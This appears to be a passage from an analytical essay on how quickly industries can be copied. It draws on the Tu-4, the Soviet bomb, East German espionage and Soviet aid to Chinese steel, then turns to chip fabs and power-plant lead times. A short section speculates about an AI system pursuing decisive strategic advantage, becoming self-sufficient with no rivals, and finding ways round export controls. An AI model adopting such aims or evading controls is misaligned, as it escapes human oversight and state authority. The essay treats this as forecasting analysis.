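In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the planes. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the war, with a pressurised cabin and remote-controlled gun turrets. A bomber of Soviet design would not have entered service until the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, a history by Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead.

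Tupolev's engineers dismantled one plane, kept another intact for reference, and used the third for training and test flights. About 900 factories and research institutes worked on the copy and produced some 105,000 drawings. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. Boeing had also needed about two years to get from a prototype contract to a first flight, though it had studied the idea before that. The Soviet engineers had less to invent than Boeing, but they had to learn more about manufacturing.

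The B-29's parts were in inches, but Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses. A sheet one sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.59 mm, so a 1.5 mm sheet would be about 6 percent thinner and a 2 mm sheet 26 percent heavier. Engineers had to recalculate the strength of the parts, and mills had to roll new thicknesses. Warfare History Network describes how factories also had to start producing unfamiliar alloys. Soviet designers used their own engines, but Ingenium notes that the cylinders resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories had built under licence. The engine, the most difficult part of the aircraft, therefore drew on an earlier purchase.

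Copying the B-29 improved Soviet industry well beyond Tupolev's bureau. Stalin wanted an exact copy, so most suppliers had to meet American specifications instead of substituting what they already made. *Carbon Copy Bomber* credits the Tu-4 with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. As a weapon, though, the Tu-4 was out of date almost as soon as the air force had it in numbers. An American jet bomber, the B-47, first flew in December 1947, and within a few years jet fighters over Korea had made daylight raids too dangerous for the B-29.

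### Documents and the first Soviet atomic bomb

In August 1949, Soviet physicists working from Klaus Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb tested a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved them one to two years, and that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. In 1951 they successfully tested a Soviet design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy, which fits his estimate.

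The documents saved so little time partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the project, feared that the Americans had planted false information, and the physicists repeated much of the work to check it. But most of the delay came from a shortage of uranium. In 1945 the country had very little of it and hardly any mines. Soviet teams searching occupied Germany found more than a hundred tons of uranium compounds. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, later said that this saved about a year, which is roughly the low estimate for the time saved by all the espionage.

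The first Soviet reactor that could make plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948. Holloway cites a 1950 CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the Soviet project, most of them in mining. Many were prisoners. Soviet leaders learned from the stolen papers which approaches would work, so they could commit to large plants with more confidence, but workers still had to mine the ore and build the plants.

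### Buying factories from Americans

Around 1930 the Soviet government had bought technology openly. In May 1929 it signed an agreement with the Ford Motor Company to build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod, a city it soon renamed Gorky. It promised to buy about $30 million worth of Ford vehicles and parts. In return, Ford supplied drawings and patents, and let Soviet engineers train at its River Rouge plant near Detroit. The Austin Company of Cleveland designed the factory, which opened in January 1932.

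Albert Kahn, the architect of Ford's largest American factories, designed a tractor plant at Stalingrad. American firms made its steel frame and shipped it across the Atlantic, and the plant opened in June 1930. Kahn's firm then sent about 25 people to run a design office in Moscow. In two years the office worked on more than 500 factories and, by the usual account, trained about 4,000 Soviet engineers and draughtsmen. The contract ended in 1932 after a dispute over payment in foreign currency.

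Even with new machines and American engineers, the Stalingrad plant struggled to start production. Its plan for July to September 1930 was 2,000 tractors, but it made 43. It reached its intended rate of 144 a day in April 1932, nearly two years after opening. Many of the workers had come straight from villages and had never used a machine tool. At Gorky, the American toolmakers Walter and Victor Reuther spent more than a year teaching toolmaking to similarly inexperienced workers.

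The Soviet Union made fewer than 2,000 motor vehicles in 1929 and about 200,000 in 1937, most of them at Gorky. A group of foreigners, small compared with the workforce, had helped start the industry in under a decade. The method was expensive, and the government paid for it partly by exporting grain, which it continued to do during a famine that killed millions.

Ford stopped making the Model A around the time the Gorky plant started. This mattered little, because a simple truck was as useful in 1940 as it had been in 1930. Being years behind mattered much more in computing.

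### Copying computers

In April 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with each other and short of software. Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government and its eastern European allies decided to build their own family of computers to run IBM's programs. They called it the Unified System, or ES after the Russian initials.

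Some leading designers opposed the plan. Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 of 1967 was one of the fastest computers in Europe, warned that copying would leave the country permanently behind. Bashir Rameev wanted to work with the British company ICL, whose engineers could have explained their designs. The planners chose IBM mainly to avoid repeating the enormous amount of work that had gone into programs for System/360.

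ES designers copied how IBM's System/360 behaved when running programs, but they had to build the circuits from Soviet parts, which were slower and less reliable. The first ES computers appeared around 1972, eight years after IBM announced System/360. By then IBM had replaced it with System/370, announced in 1970. ES models comparable to System/370 appeared from about 1977.

The copiers were therefore seven or eight years behind both times. A copier who can start only when a rival's product is on sale, and who needs seven years to copy it, will stay at least seven years behind unless copying gets faster or the rival slows down. Transistor counts per chip were doubling about every two years, so a seven-year lag meant chips with roughly a tenth as many transistors.

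Whether copying caused the lag is less clear. The ES programme gave the Eastern bloc a common standard and produced more than 15,000 machines. Lebedev's designs would have needed Soviet chips, and the chip industry was behind too. Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that a minister in the 1960s gave Soviet engineers three months to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly. Engineers can photograph a chip's circuits under a microscope, but the photographs don't show how pure the chemicals were or how long each step took. Without those details, a factory gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

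### What the East German spies achieved

East Germany's records make it possible to measure how stolen information affected productivity. Its foreign intelligence service logged almost 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West between 1968 and 1989, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used keywords to match these items to 16 industries. They tested whether the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany narrowed more in an industry during the three years after informants sent more information about it. They controlled for lasting differences between industries, general changes from year to year, patents, and the initial gap.

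Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated a loss of about 6 percent. Both effects are small compared with the productivity gap. They also estimated in the working paper that West Germany was 2.9 times as productive in 1989, which puts East Germany at about 35 percent of the western level. A 13.3 percent reduction would have lowered that to 30 percent.

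The spies may have concentrated on industries that would have caught up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation from informants already in place in 1970, and then only the variation from productive informants who stopped reporting, mostly for reasons that probably had little to do with the industry's prospects. Both methods gave larger estimated effects than the main method. The productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries also did not narrow in the industries that the spies favoured, so West German growth alone probably doesn't explain the result.

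Most of the benefit came from the 2.8 percent of assessed items that the service's evaluators rated "very valuable". Items they rated as low in value also seemed to help, which suggests that the ratings were unreliable or the estimates noisy.

Espionage also worked best where East Germany was already fairly productive. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the biggest gap, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers near the frontier could make better use of what they received.

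East German spies targeted electronics more than any other industry. It accounted for about two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry. Yet West German productivity in electronics and computers rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the East German intelligence service for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Within two years informants had delivered a sample and manufacturing information, and in September 1988 the company presented a chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips since 1986, but East Germany never did. In October 1989 its planning chief reported that its microelectronics cost several times the international level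 to make and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

Espionage also seems to have discouraged domestic research, since industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the service's files that the programme failed because secrecy and reliance on theft weakened East German science. Glitz and Meyersson think the productivity gains make it a success overall. The loss of patents may have done little economic harm, since Frieling's master's thesis, *Innovation Under Central Planning* (2021), found no significant link between East German patents and later productivity growth.

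### Machines with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build whole industries by duplicating Soviet factories. For each plant, it would supply machinery and about three years of training by Soviet experts. The training included the "scientific management" that Soviet planners had adopted from the United States in the early 1930s. After the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines in July 1960.

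Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used this break to separate the value of the machines from the value of the training. They followed 304 steel plants through annual reports from 1949 to 2000. By the time of the break, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

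Accidents largely determined which Chinese plants received Soviet equipment and training. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to duplicate a blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviets shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts set out late because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and they had trained only the workers at Baotou when Moscow called them home. The American economist Gardner Clark visited in the early 1960s. He found that Baotou was making high-quality steel, while workers at Tangshan were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping much of what they made. Taiyuan still had its old equipment.

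Across all 304 plants, the machines alone gave a temporary advantage. After two years, plants that received only machinery produced no more steel than plants that received nothing, perhaps because they were still learning to use the machines. After seven years they produced 12 percent more. That lead then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years, while the advantage of the trained plants kept growing.

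| Years after the transfer | Steel output with machinery only, compared with neither | Steel output with machinery and training, compared with machinery only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant difference | 7.9% higher |
| 20 | Lead fading out | 19.1% higher |
| 40 | No significant difference | 48.7% higher |

Productivity followed the same pattern. The number of workers and the amounts of coke and iron did not differ significantly between the groups, so the trained plants got more from similar inputs. Some of what the experts taught was simple, such as systematic sampling, which cut the time needed to find the chemical composition of molten metal from 50 minutes to two and let workers correct a batch before it was finished. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance.

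A bigger reason for the lasting effect is that the trained plants learned to improve. When steelmakers elsewhere began blowing oxygen through molten iron, the trained plants developed their own version of the process, though China was largely cut off from the West. They later replaced the Soviet furnaces with more modern ones and opened schools for their own technicians. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to do these things than plants that had received nothing.

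The Soviet machinery came with blueprints, so a lack of drawings probably doesn't explain the difference, although the experts took their papers home in 1960. The training also didn't take a huge number of teachers. The Soviet foreign ministry counted 5,092 technical personnel in China between 1952 and 1959, roughly one for every thousand of the about 5.5 million people the projects employed.

Giorcelli and Li could not run a true experiment, but before the transfers the three groups had similar output, output trends, staff and access to raw materials. No plant received training without new machinery, so the results don't show what training could have achieved with the old equipment. Managers in a planned economy also had weak incentives to improve, and foreign advice was mostly unavailable. In a market economy, a plant that received only machinery might have caught up by hiring someone from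 Baotou.

### What an AI system would share with the copiers

Like Tupolev and the East German planners, an AI system that tried to reproduce an industry would have extensive documents and possibly a strong reason to persist. But it might lack the most important documents. The few "very valuable" items in the East German files presumably included company secrets, which a model that had read only public text would not have seen.

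The system would probably not share the copiers' shortage of skilled engineers. In the late 1980s the East German service typically took about four months to judge how good a piece of information was, while copies of a capable model could plausibly read a whole year's intake in a day. They could also have drawn the Tu-4 much faster than Tupolev's engineers did. But drawing took only about the first of the project's two years, so faster drawing would have saved at most about a year unless the factories could also work faster. The need for uranium and reactors limited the speed of the bomb project.

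An AI system's greatest speed advantage over these copiers could be in training. The 91 Chinese plants that had only machinery needed teachers but never got them. If one copy of an AI system had learned the work at Baotou, another copy could have started at Tangshan the next day, given the same sensors and equipment.

It is harder to predict whether an AI system would be isolated from suppliers. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and Engelsberg Ideas' *How East Germany lost the battle for technology* describes how West German pressure on other countries kept East Germany dependent on Soviet goodwill for its trade until 1970. An AI system working for an ordinary company could buy from the same suppliers as everyone else, but governments could cut it off, as the United States now tries to do with China's most advanced chipmakers. The Soviet Union could survive an embargo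 because it had its own mines, mills and workforce, whereas an AI system would start with none of these.

A lag matters more to an actor that has rivals. The ES computers competed poorly with IBM's because their designs were seven years old, and an actor still seeking a decisive strategic advantage would face opponents with the newest chips. A self-sufficient AI with no rivals left could manage with seven-year-old chips if it could make them.

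## Moving leading-edge chip production to new places

East Germany never mass-produced its copy of a 1-megabit memory chip, and today's most advanced chips are far harder to make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs, produces most of them. The U.S., Japanese and Chinese governments have spent heavily to establish this kind of production at home, with very different results so far.

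### Why yield matters so much

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film, and start again on the next layer. A leading-edge fab makes the newest generation of chips. The industry labels generations in nanometres (nm). These labels no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but a lower number means smaller and more efficient transistors.

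A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, so tiny failure rates add up. If each of 1,000 steps spares 99.9 percent of the chips, only 37 percent survive them all. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent do. The share of chips on a wafer that work is the yield, and engineers often estimate it from the area of the chip, A, and the number of fatal defects per unit of area, D:

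Y = e^(−A × D)

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

Suppose it costs $20,000 to process a wafer that has room for 60 of the large chips. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each working chip costs about $740. With 0.5 defects, only about one chip per wafer works, so each working chip costs about $18,000. Designers limit the loss by adding spare circuits and selling partly faulty chips as slower models, but two fabs with the same machines can still have very different costs.

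Engineers raise yield by finding the causes of defects one at a time. Their usual test chip is a block of SRAM, a type of memory that repeats the same small cell millions of times. When a cell fails, its address gives its position, so engineers can cut through that spot and examine it under an electron microscope. A ring of failures on a wafer may mean that a chamber heats unevenly, and a straight line may mean that the wafer was scratched. Engineers then try a fix and run more wafers.

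TSMC's 2 nm process had a yield of over 50 percent on an SRAM test chip in April 2023, over 80 percent a year later and over 90 percent in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). By the yield formula, defects per test chip fell by about two thirds in the first year and by half in the second. Mass production started at the end of 2025. Only about eight full runs fit end to end in two years, so engineers overlap them and send some wafers through only part of the process.

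### Copying what nobody wrote down

Many unrecorded conditions in a fab affect its yield. Intel ran into this whenever it moved a process from the fab that developed it to a high-volume fab. Engineers at the receiving fab used to treat the move as a chance to install newer machines or improve a step, and yields suffered.

To move a process from one fab to another, Intel used a rule it named Copy Exactly, which its engineer Chris McDonald described in the company's technical journal in 1998. The receiving fab copies everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Engineers then compare the two fabs' machine settings, the result of each step, the electrical behaviour of the transistors, and finally the yield. If something doesn't match, they look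 for the difference between the fabs instead of adjusting the recipe to compensate.

A team can copy a condition without knowing why it matters. A team that followed this rule when copying a working Fogbank plant would have kept the essential impurity without knowing about it. But the rule requires a working original and suppliers who still sell the same machines and chemicals. It also slows improvement, because a change in one fab has to be made in all the others.

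### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough local workers who could install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local building unions, and it had already sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. Production began in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised schedule.

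TSMC's Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, which the company had been mass-producing in Taiwan since 2022. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that yield in early production was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. He had an incentive to promote the plant, but its financial results lend his claim some support. The site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TSMC also told a visiting Taiwanese official that it had not expected the trial run to go so smoothly.

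TSMC is building its later Arizona fabs faster than its first. It is due to start moving equipment into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC expects the second fab to start mass production in the second half of 2027, a year earlier than planned. Building an overseas fab used to take the company about six quarters, and the first one in Arizona took up to three years. Construction now takes four or five quarters, which Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) attributes to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. TSMC raised its commitment to Arizona to $265 billion in July 2026, and a single 2 nm fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm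 fabs* (2026).

The suppliers have moved less completely than the staff. Several Taiwanese chemical companies have set up in Arizona, but TSMC told the same official in 2026 that it hoped more makers of chemicals and equipment would follow. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that the company was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona because this was cheaper than buying it in the United States. Some AI chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins chips to each other and to their memory (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*).

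Arizona therefore shows that a company can move its own leading-edge process in about four and a half years if it uses its own staff and the process already works. It is weak evidence about whether anyone else could move one.

### Rapidus and a process from a laboratory

The Japanese government and eight large companies set up Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips on the island of Hokkaido. Japanese companies had stopped developing smaller processes at about 40 nm, so Rapidus licensed a process from IBM. IBM had made a 2 nm test chip in its research laboratory in 2021, but it had sold its fabs years earlier. Rapidus's engineers could learn how IBM made working transistors in the laboratory, but IBM had no high-volume plant for them to copy.

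Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM in New York State, and about half had returned by June 2025, according to The Japan News' *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). About ten IBM engineers work in Hokkaido. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* puts the investment needed for mass production at about 4 trillion yen (roughly $26 billion), of which 1.7 trillion yen was committed by February 2026.

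Rapidus opened its pilot line in April 2025 and had made working transistors by July. The next big step was SRAM. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Rapidus missed its target of demonstrating working SRAM by the summer of 2026 and was struggling with dust in its clean room. Tom's Hardware infers a yield of zero, but Bloomberg did not specify whether individual cells fail or only larger arrays fall short.

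In December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. A spokesperson blamed customers' rising requirements, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei blamed technical difficulties and expects the company to make only small quantities of simpler chips, for uses such as cars and robots, in the year to March 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*. TSMC needed two and a half years to get from a yield of about half on its SRAM test chip to mass production, and Rapidus hasn't announced any SRAM yield, so the later date is more likely.

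Rapidus plans to learn faster by processing wafers one at a time, whereas most fabs process them in batches at some steps. This lets engineers measure each wafer and correct the settings before the next (Jacobs, *Japan wants back into the chip race*). The idea is sensible, but nobody has yet tried it at this scale. Tom's Hardware suggests that the unusual transport system it requires may be one source of the dust.

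### SMIC and Huawei without the newest machines

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and Huawei, which makes phones and AI chips, is its most important customer for advanced chips. Unlike Rapidus, SMIC can't buy the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because of export controls. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, many of which it bought from ASML, the Dutch company that also makes the EUV machines. To print fine details, it exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Xataka's *ASML advierte* explains that every extra pass slows production and adds errors, which lowers the yield.

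Know-how came with people here too. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, had previously led chip development at TSMC and Samsung.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that, after a teardown, analysts classed SMIC's process as 7 nm, with denser circuits than before but much worse efficiency than foreign rivals. TSMC has sold 7 nm chips since 2018. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

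Neither company publishes yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, about double the share a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. Costs are just as hard to determine, though one state fund for the Chinese chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024.

Huawei is also trying to make smaller transistors less necessary. Its Logic Folding technique splits a circuit into stacked layers, which shortens the wires between transistors. The company claims 55 percent higher density and 41 percent better energy efficiency than current Chinese processes allow, but stacking requires extremely precise alignment, according to Cnews.cz's *Huawei tvrdí, že porazila protičínské sankce* (2026). A phone that went on sale in October 2026 uses the technique, but independent tests are still needed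 to verify the claimed gains.

### A machine that only one company sells

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. These machines print with 13.5 nm light, compared with 193 nm for the best DUV machines, so they can print in one pass a pattern that would take a DUV machine several. Each has more than 100,000 components and costs roughly $200 million to $300 million. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

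Two subsystems, the light source and the mirrors, are especially hard to replace. In the light source, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the source. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and only about 2 percent is left after eleven reflections, so the source needs to be very powerful. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, which take months to make and align.

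In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, according to Jacobs's summary in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines, partly with components from old ones bought second-hand. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip, and its optics were well behind those of Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Recruits received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and identity cards with false names, according to 최's *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*.

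In the autumn of 2026, the start-up Landau Flint showed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the smaller model produces more than 15 watts and runs continuously for over 100 hours. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and far longer runs. Staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years.

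Most published forecasts are longer than the project's own. Kyriasoglou and Engle report in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* that the head of Zeiss's chip division thinks 15 years is a reasonable assumption for China to develop EUV machines, and that UBS analysts expect at least a decade. Low and colleagues put commercial-scale production in the late 2030s. These dates don't necessarily contradict the 2030 target, which is only for first working chips. ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machines in 2010, and chipmakers began to use the technology in volume around 2019. A similar gap after 2030 would also put volume production in the late 2030s.

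Executives at ASML and Zeiss have a reason to reassure their shareholders, and they have been too confident before. In 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years", at about the time the Shenzhen team finished its prototype. China also knows which approach works, which ASML didn't know when it started. But a machine that produces light is weak evidence that China can build one that prints good wafers all day for years.

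### Which delays intelligence could shorten

More intelligence would probably speed up the process learning that is holding up Rapidus. A capable AI system could study the measurements from every wafer and choose better experiments. If it needed half as many successive runs as TSMC did, raising the yield from 50 to 90 percent might take one year instead of two. It would still have to wait for each wafer, and at first it wouldn't have TSMC's records, which are secret.

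The saving could be larger for China's substitute machines, at least in years, because much of the ten to fifteen years is design, modelling and troubleshooting, which a large number of good engineers could do faster. Polishing and testing the mirrors would then take up a bigger share of the remaining time. The export controls are a political decision, so intelligence alone wouldn't get ASML to sell, though an AI system might find ways round the controls, as people already do when they buy old machines at auction.

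Better preparation could shorten only part of the construction time. TSMC cut its overseas building time by learning local rules and suppliers, so a well-prepared newcomer might avoid some of the original delay on the first attempt. The remaining year or so is mostly physical work. Wei said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan because every step needed a permit. Software could prepare the applications overnight, but officials decide how long to spend on them, and a government in a hurry can waive the permits altogether.

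The worker shortage in Arizona was mainly a shortage of people who had installed such equipment before. An AI system might guide less experienced technicians, or eventually do the work itself with robots, though the biology trial gives little reason to think the chatbots of 2025 could have provided that guidance. TSMC also had trouble getting visas, which are another matter that governments decide.

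Supplier capacity limits what both money and intelligence can achieve. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). A wealthy buyer can outbid the others, but until ASML and Zeiss expand, that only changes who gets the machines. ASML is trying to build each machine faster, and better engineering could help.

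### Would chips limit a fast build-out?

Automated factories would need chips to run their robots and do their planning. In 2026 Damon Binder estimated how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with today's production methods. Some readers asked whether chips would slow this down, and one thought it plausible that doubling leading-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital. Chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, the waits between deciding to build something and first using it. The commenter was unsure whether massively increased spending could make up for that. The problem might appear only after several doublings.

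Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip sector can compensate for long lead times. If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, builders have to start fabs today for an economy eight times as large. They can afford this if chips make up 1 percent of all capital, but not if they make up half. He added that he had not studied the sector in detail and might have missed a problem hidden within a broader category.

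His answer depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In his central estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker. He conceded that growth could slow a great deal if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, or about $3.3 million per worker, but he expects such costs to fall quickly.

Binder and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Binder's estimate is for an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth, and in that economy his argument seems right. The commenter was worried about getting there from today's economy, which has one maker of EUV machines and one maker of their mirrors. ASML has shipped roughly 300 EUV machines, so at 80 a year it would take almost four years to double that number. Automated factories could presumably expand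 faster than a company that has to hire and train people, but they would first need the know-how to make the mirrors. Chips therefore seem more likely to slow the first few doublings than the later ones, though the commenter also doubted that they would prevent a fairly fast expansion.

Plants in many countries make older generations of chips, which don't need EUV machines. SMIC's work suggests that a manufacturer can make fairly advanced chips without the newest equipment if it accepts higher costs and chips that use more electricity. An economy short of EUV machines could do the same and build more power stations to supply the extra electricity.

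## How long mines, power plants and factories take to build

The extra power stations needed to run less efficient chips would take years to build. A company that orders a large gas turbine, the engine in most new gas-fired power stations, waits about five years for delivery, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). That is about four times as long as TSMC now needs to build a chip fab in Arizona.

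### Current lead times

The table compares usual times with recent fast cases. For mines, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) averages the times for 232 projects in the records of the data company S&P Global. For transformers, the International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed the industry for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). The IEA estimated the range for transmission lines in 2023. Most of the other times are intervals between dates that companies and governments announced.

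| Project | Usual time | Recent fast case |
|---|---|---|
| New mine, discovery to production | 14 years for mines that opened, 16 including those still waiting | About 5 years: Kakula copper mine, DR Congo |
| Large transformer, order to delivery | Up to 4 years | No clear case, but the average wait was about half as long in 2021 |
| Large gas turbine, order to delivery | About 5 years | Months, for small rented turbines in Memphis, United States |
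| Nuclear reactor, first concrete to grid | World average about 10 years; Vogtle 3, United States, 10; Flamanville 3, France, 17 | About 5 years: Zhangzhou 1, China |
| Long transmission line, planning to use | 5 to 15 years | Under 2 years for construction alone: Hami–Chongqing, China |
| Car factory, ground-breaking to first cars | About 2 years: Tesla, near Berlin | 9 months: Tesla, Shanghai |

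The mine figures probably overstate how long a determined builder would need, because they start at discovery, and a company may leave a deposit alone for years while prices are low. At Kakula the owner already held the licence and had been exploring nearby, which helped. Manalo's average also depends on which mines he counts. The 203 that have opened took an average of 14 years, while the 29 that have completed feasibility studies but not opened are on track to take nearly 30. S&P Global's (2024) much-quoted figure of almost 29 years for American mines also includes mines that haven't opened. S&P Global (2025) put the American average at 19.1 years and the world average at 15.5.

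Practice seems to matter a great deal in building reactors. China accounted for nine of the ten reactors on which construction began in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), so its crews and suppliers move from one reactor to the next. France had not started building a reactor for about 16 years when it began Flamanville 3, and that gap probably did the same kind of damage as the gap in submarine orders at Barrow.

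### One power station, stage by stage

In most projects, the builder gets permits and finance, waits for suppliers to deliver equipment, constructs the plant, and commissions it, which means testing it and bringing it up to normal output. These stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. The finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before.

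In a plausible schedule for a gas power station, using round numbers, permits and finance take 18 months. The developer reserves a turbine on the first day, and it arrives 60 months later. Once the permits are granted, a crew spends 15 months on foundations and buildings. Installing the turbine takes 9 months and can't start until both the turbine and the foundations are ready. Commissioning takes another 6 months.

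The chain of steps through permits and foundations takes 18 + 15 + 9 + 6 = 48 months. The chain through the turbine takes 60 + 9 + 6 = 75 months, so the station takes 75 months, and the crew could start digging as late as month 45 without delaying it.

| Change to the plan | Months until the station is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Permits and finance take no time | 75 |
| Commissioning goes twice as fast | 72 |
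| All construction goes twice as fast | 70.5 |
| The turbine arrives in half the time | 48 |
| The turbine arrives on the first day | 48 |
| The turbine arrives on the first day, and permits and finance take no time | 30 |

With instant permits, the project would not finish any sooner, because the developer would still be waiting for the turbine. Halving the wait for the turbine saves 27 months, but eliminating it saves no more, because the project then has to wait for permits and foundations. To finish much sooner, a planner therefore has to shorten several stages, starting with the one currently holding up the rest.

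### Two fast projects

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is usually said to have taken 168 days to build. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and was making trial cars by October. It had signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and bought the land that autumn, so the first cars came about 15 months after the deal, which is still very fast.

Shanghai's government badly wanted the plant. Officials approved the plans in parts, so crews could build one section while Tesla was still designing the next. Chinese banks lent much of the money. Tesla also had little to invent, because the production line was a simpler version of the one in California. Only about 30 percent of the parts came from China at first, so the plant could open before local suppliers were ready.

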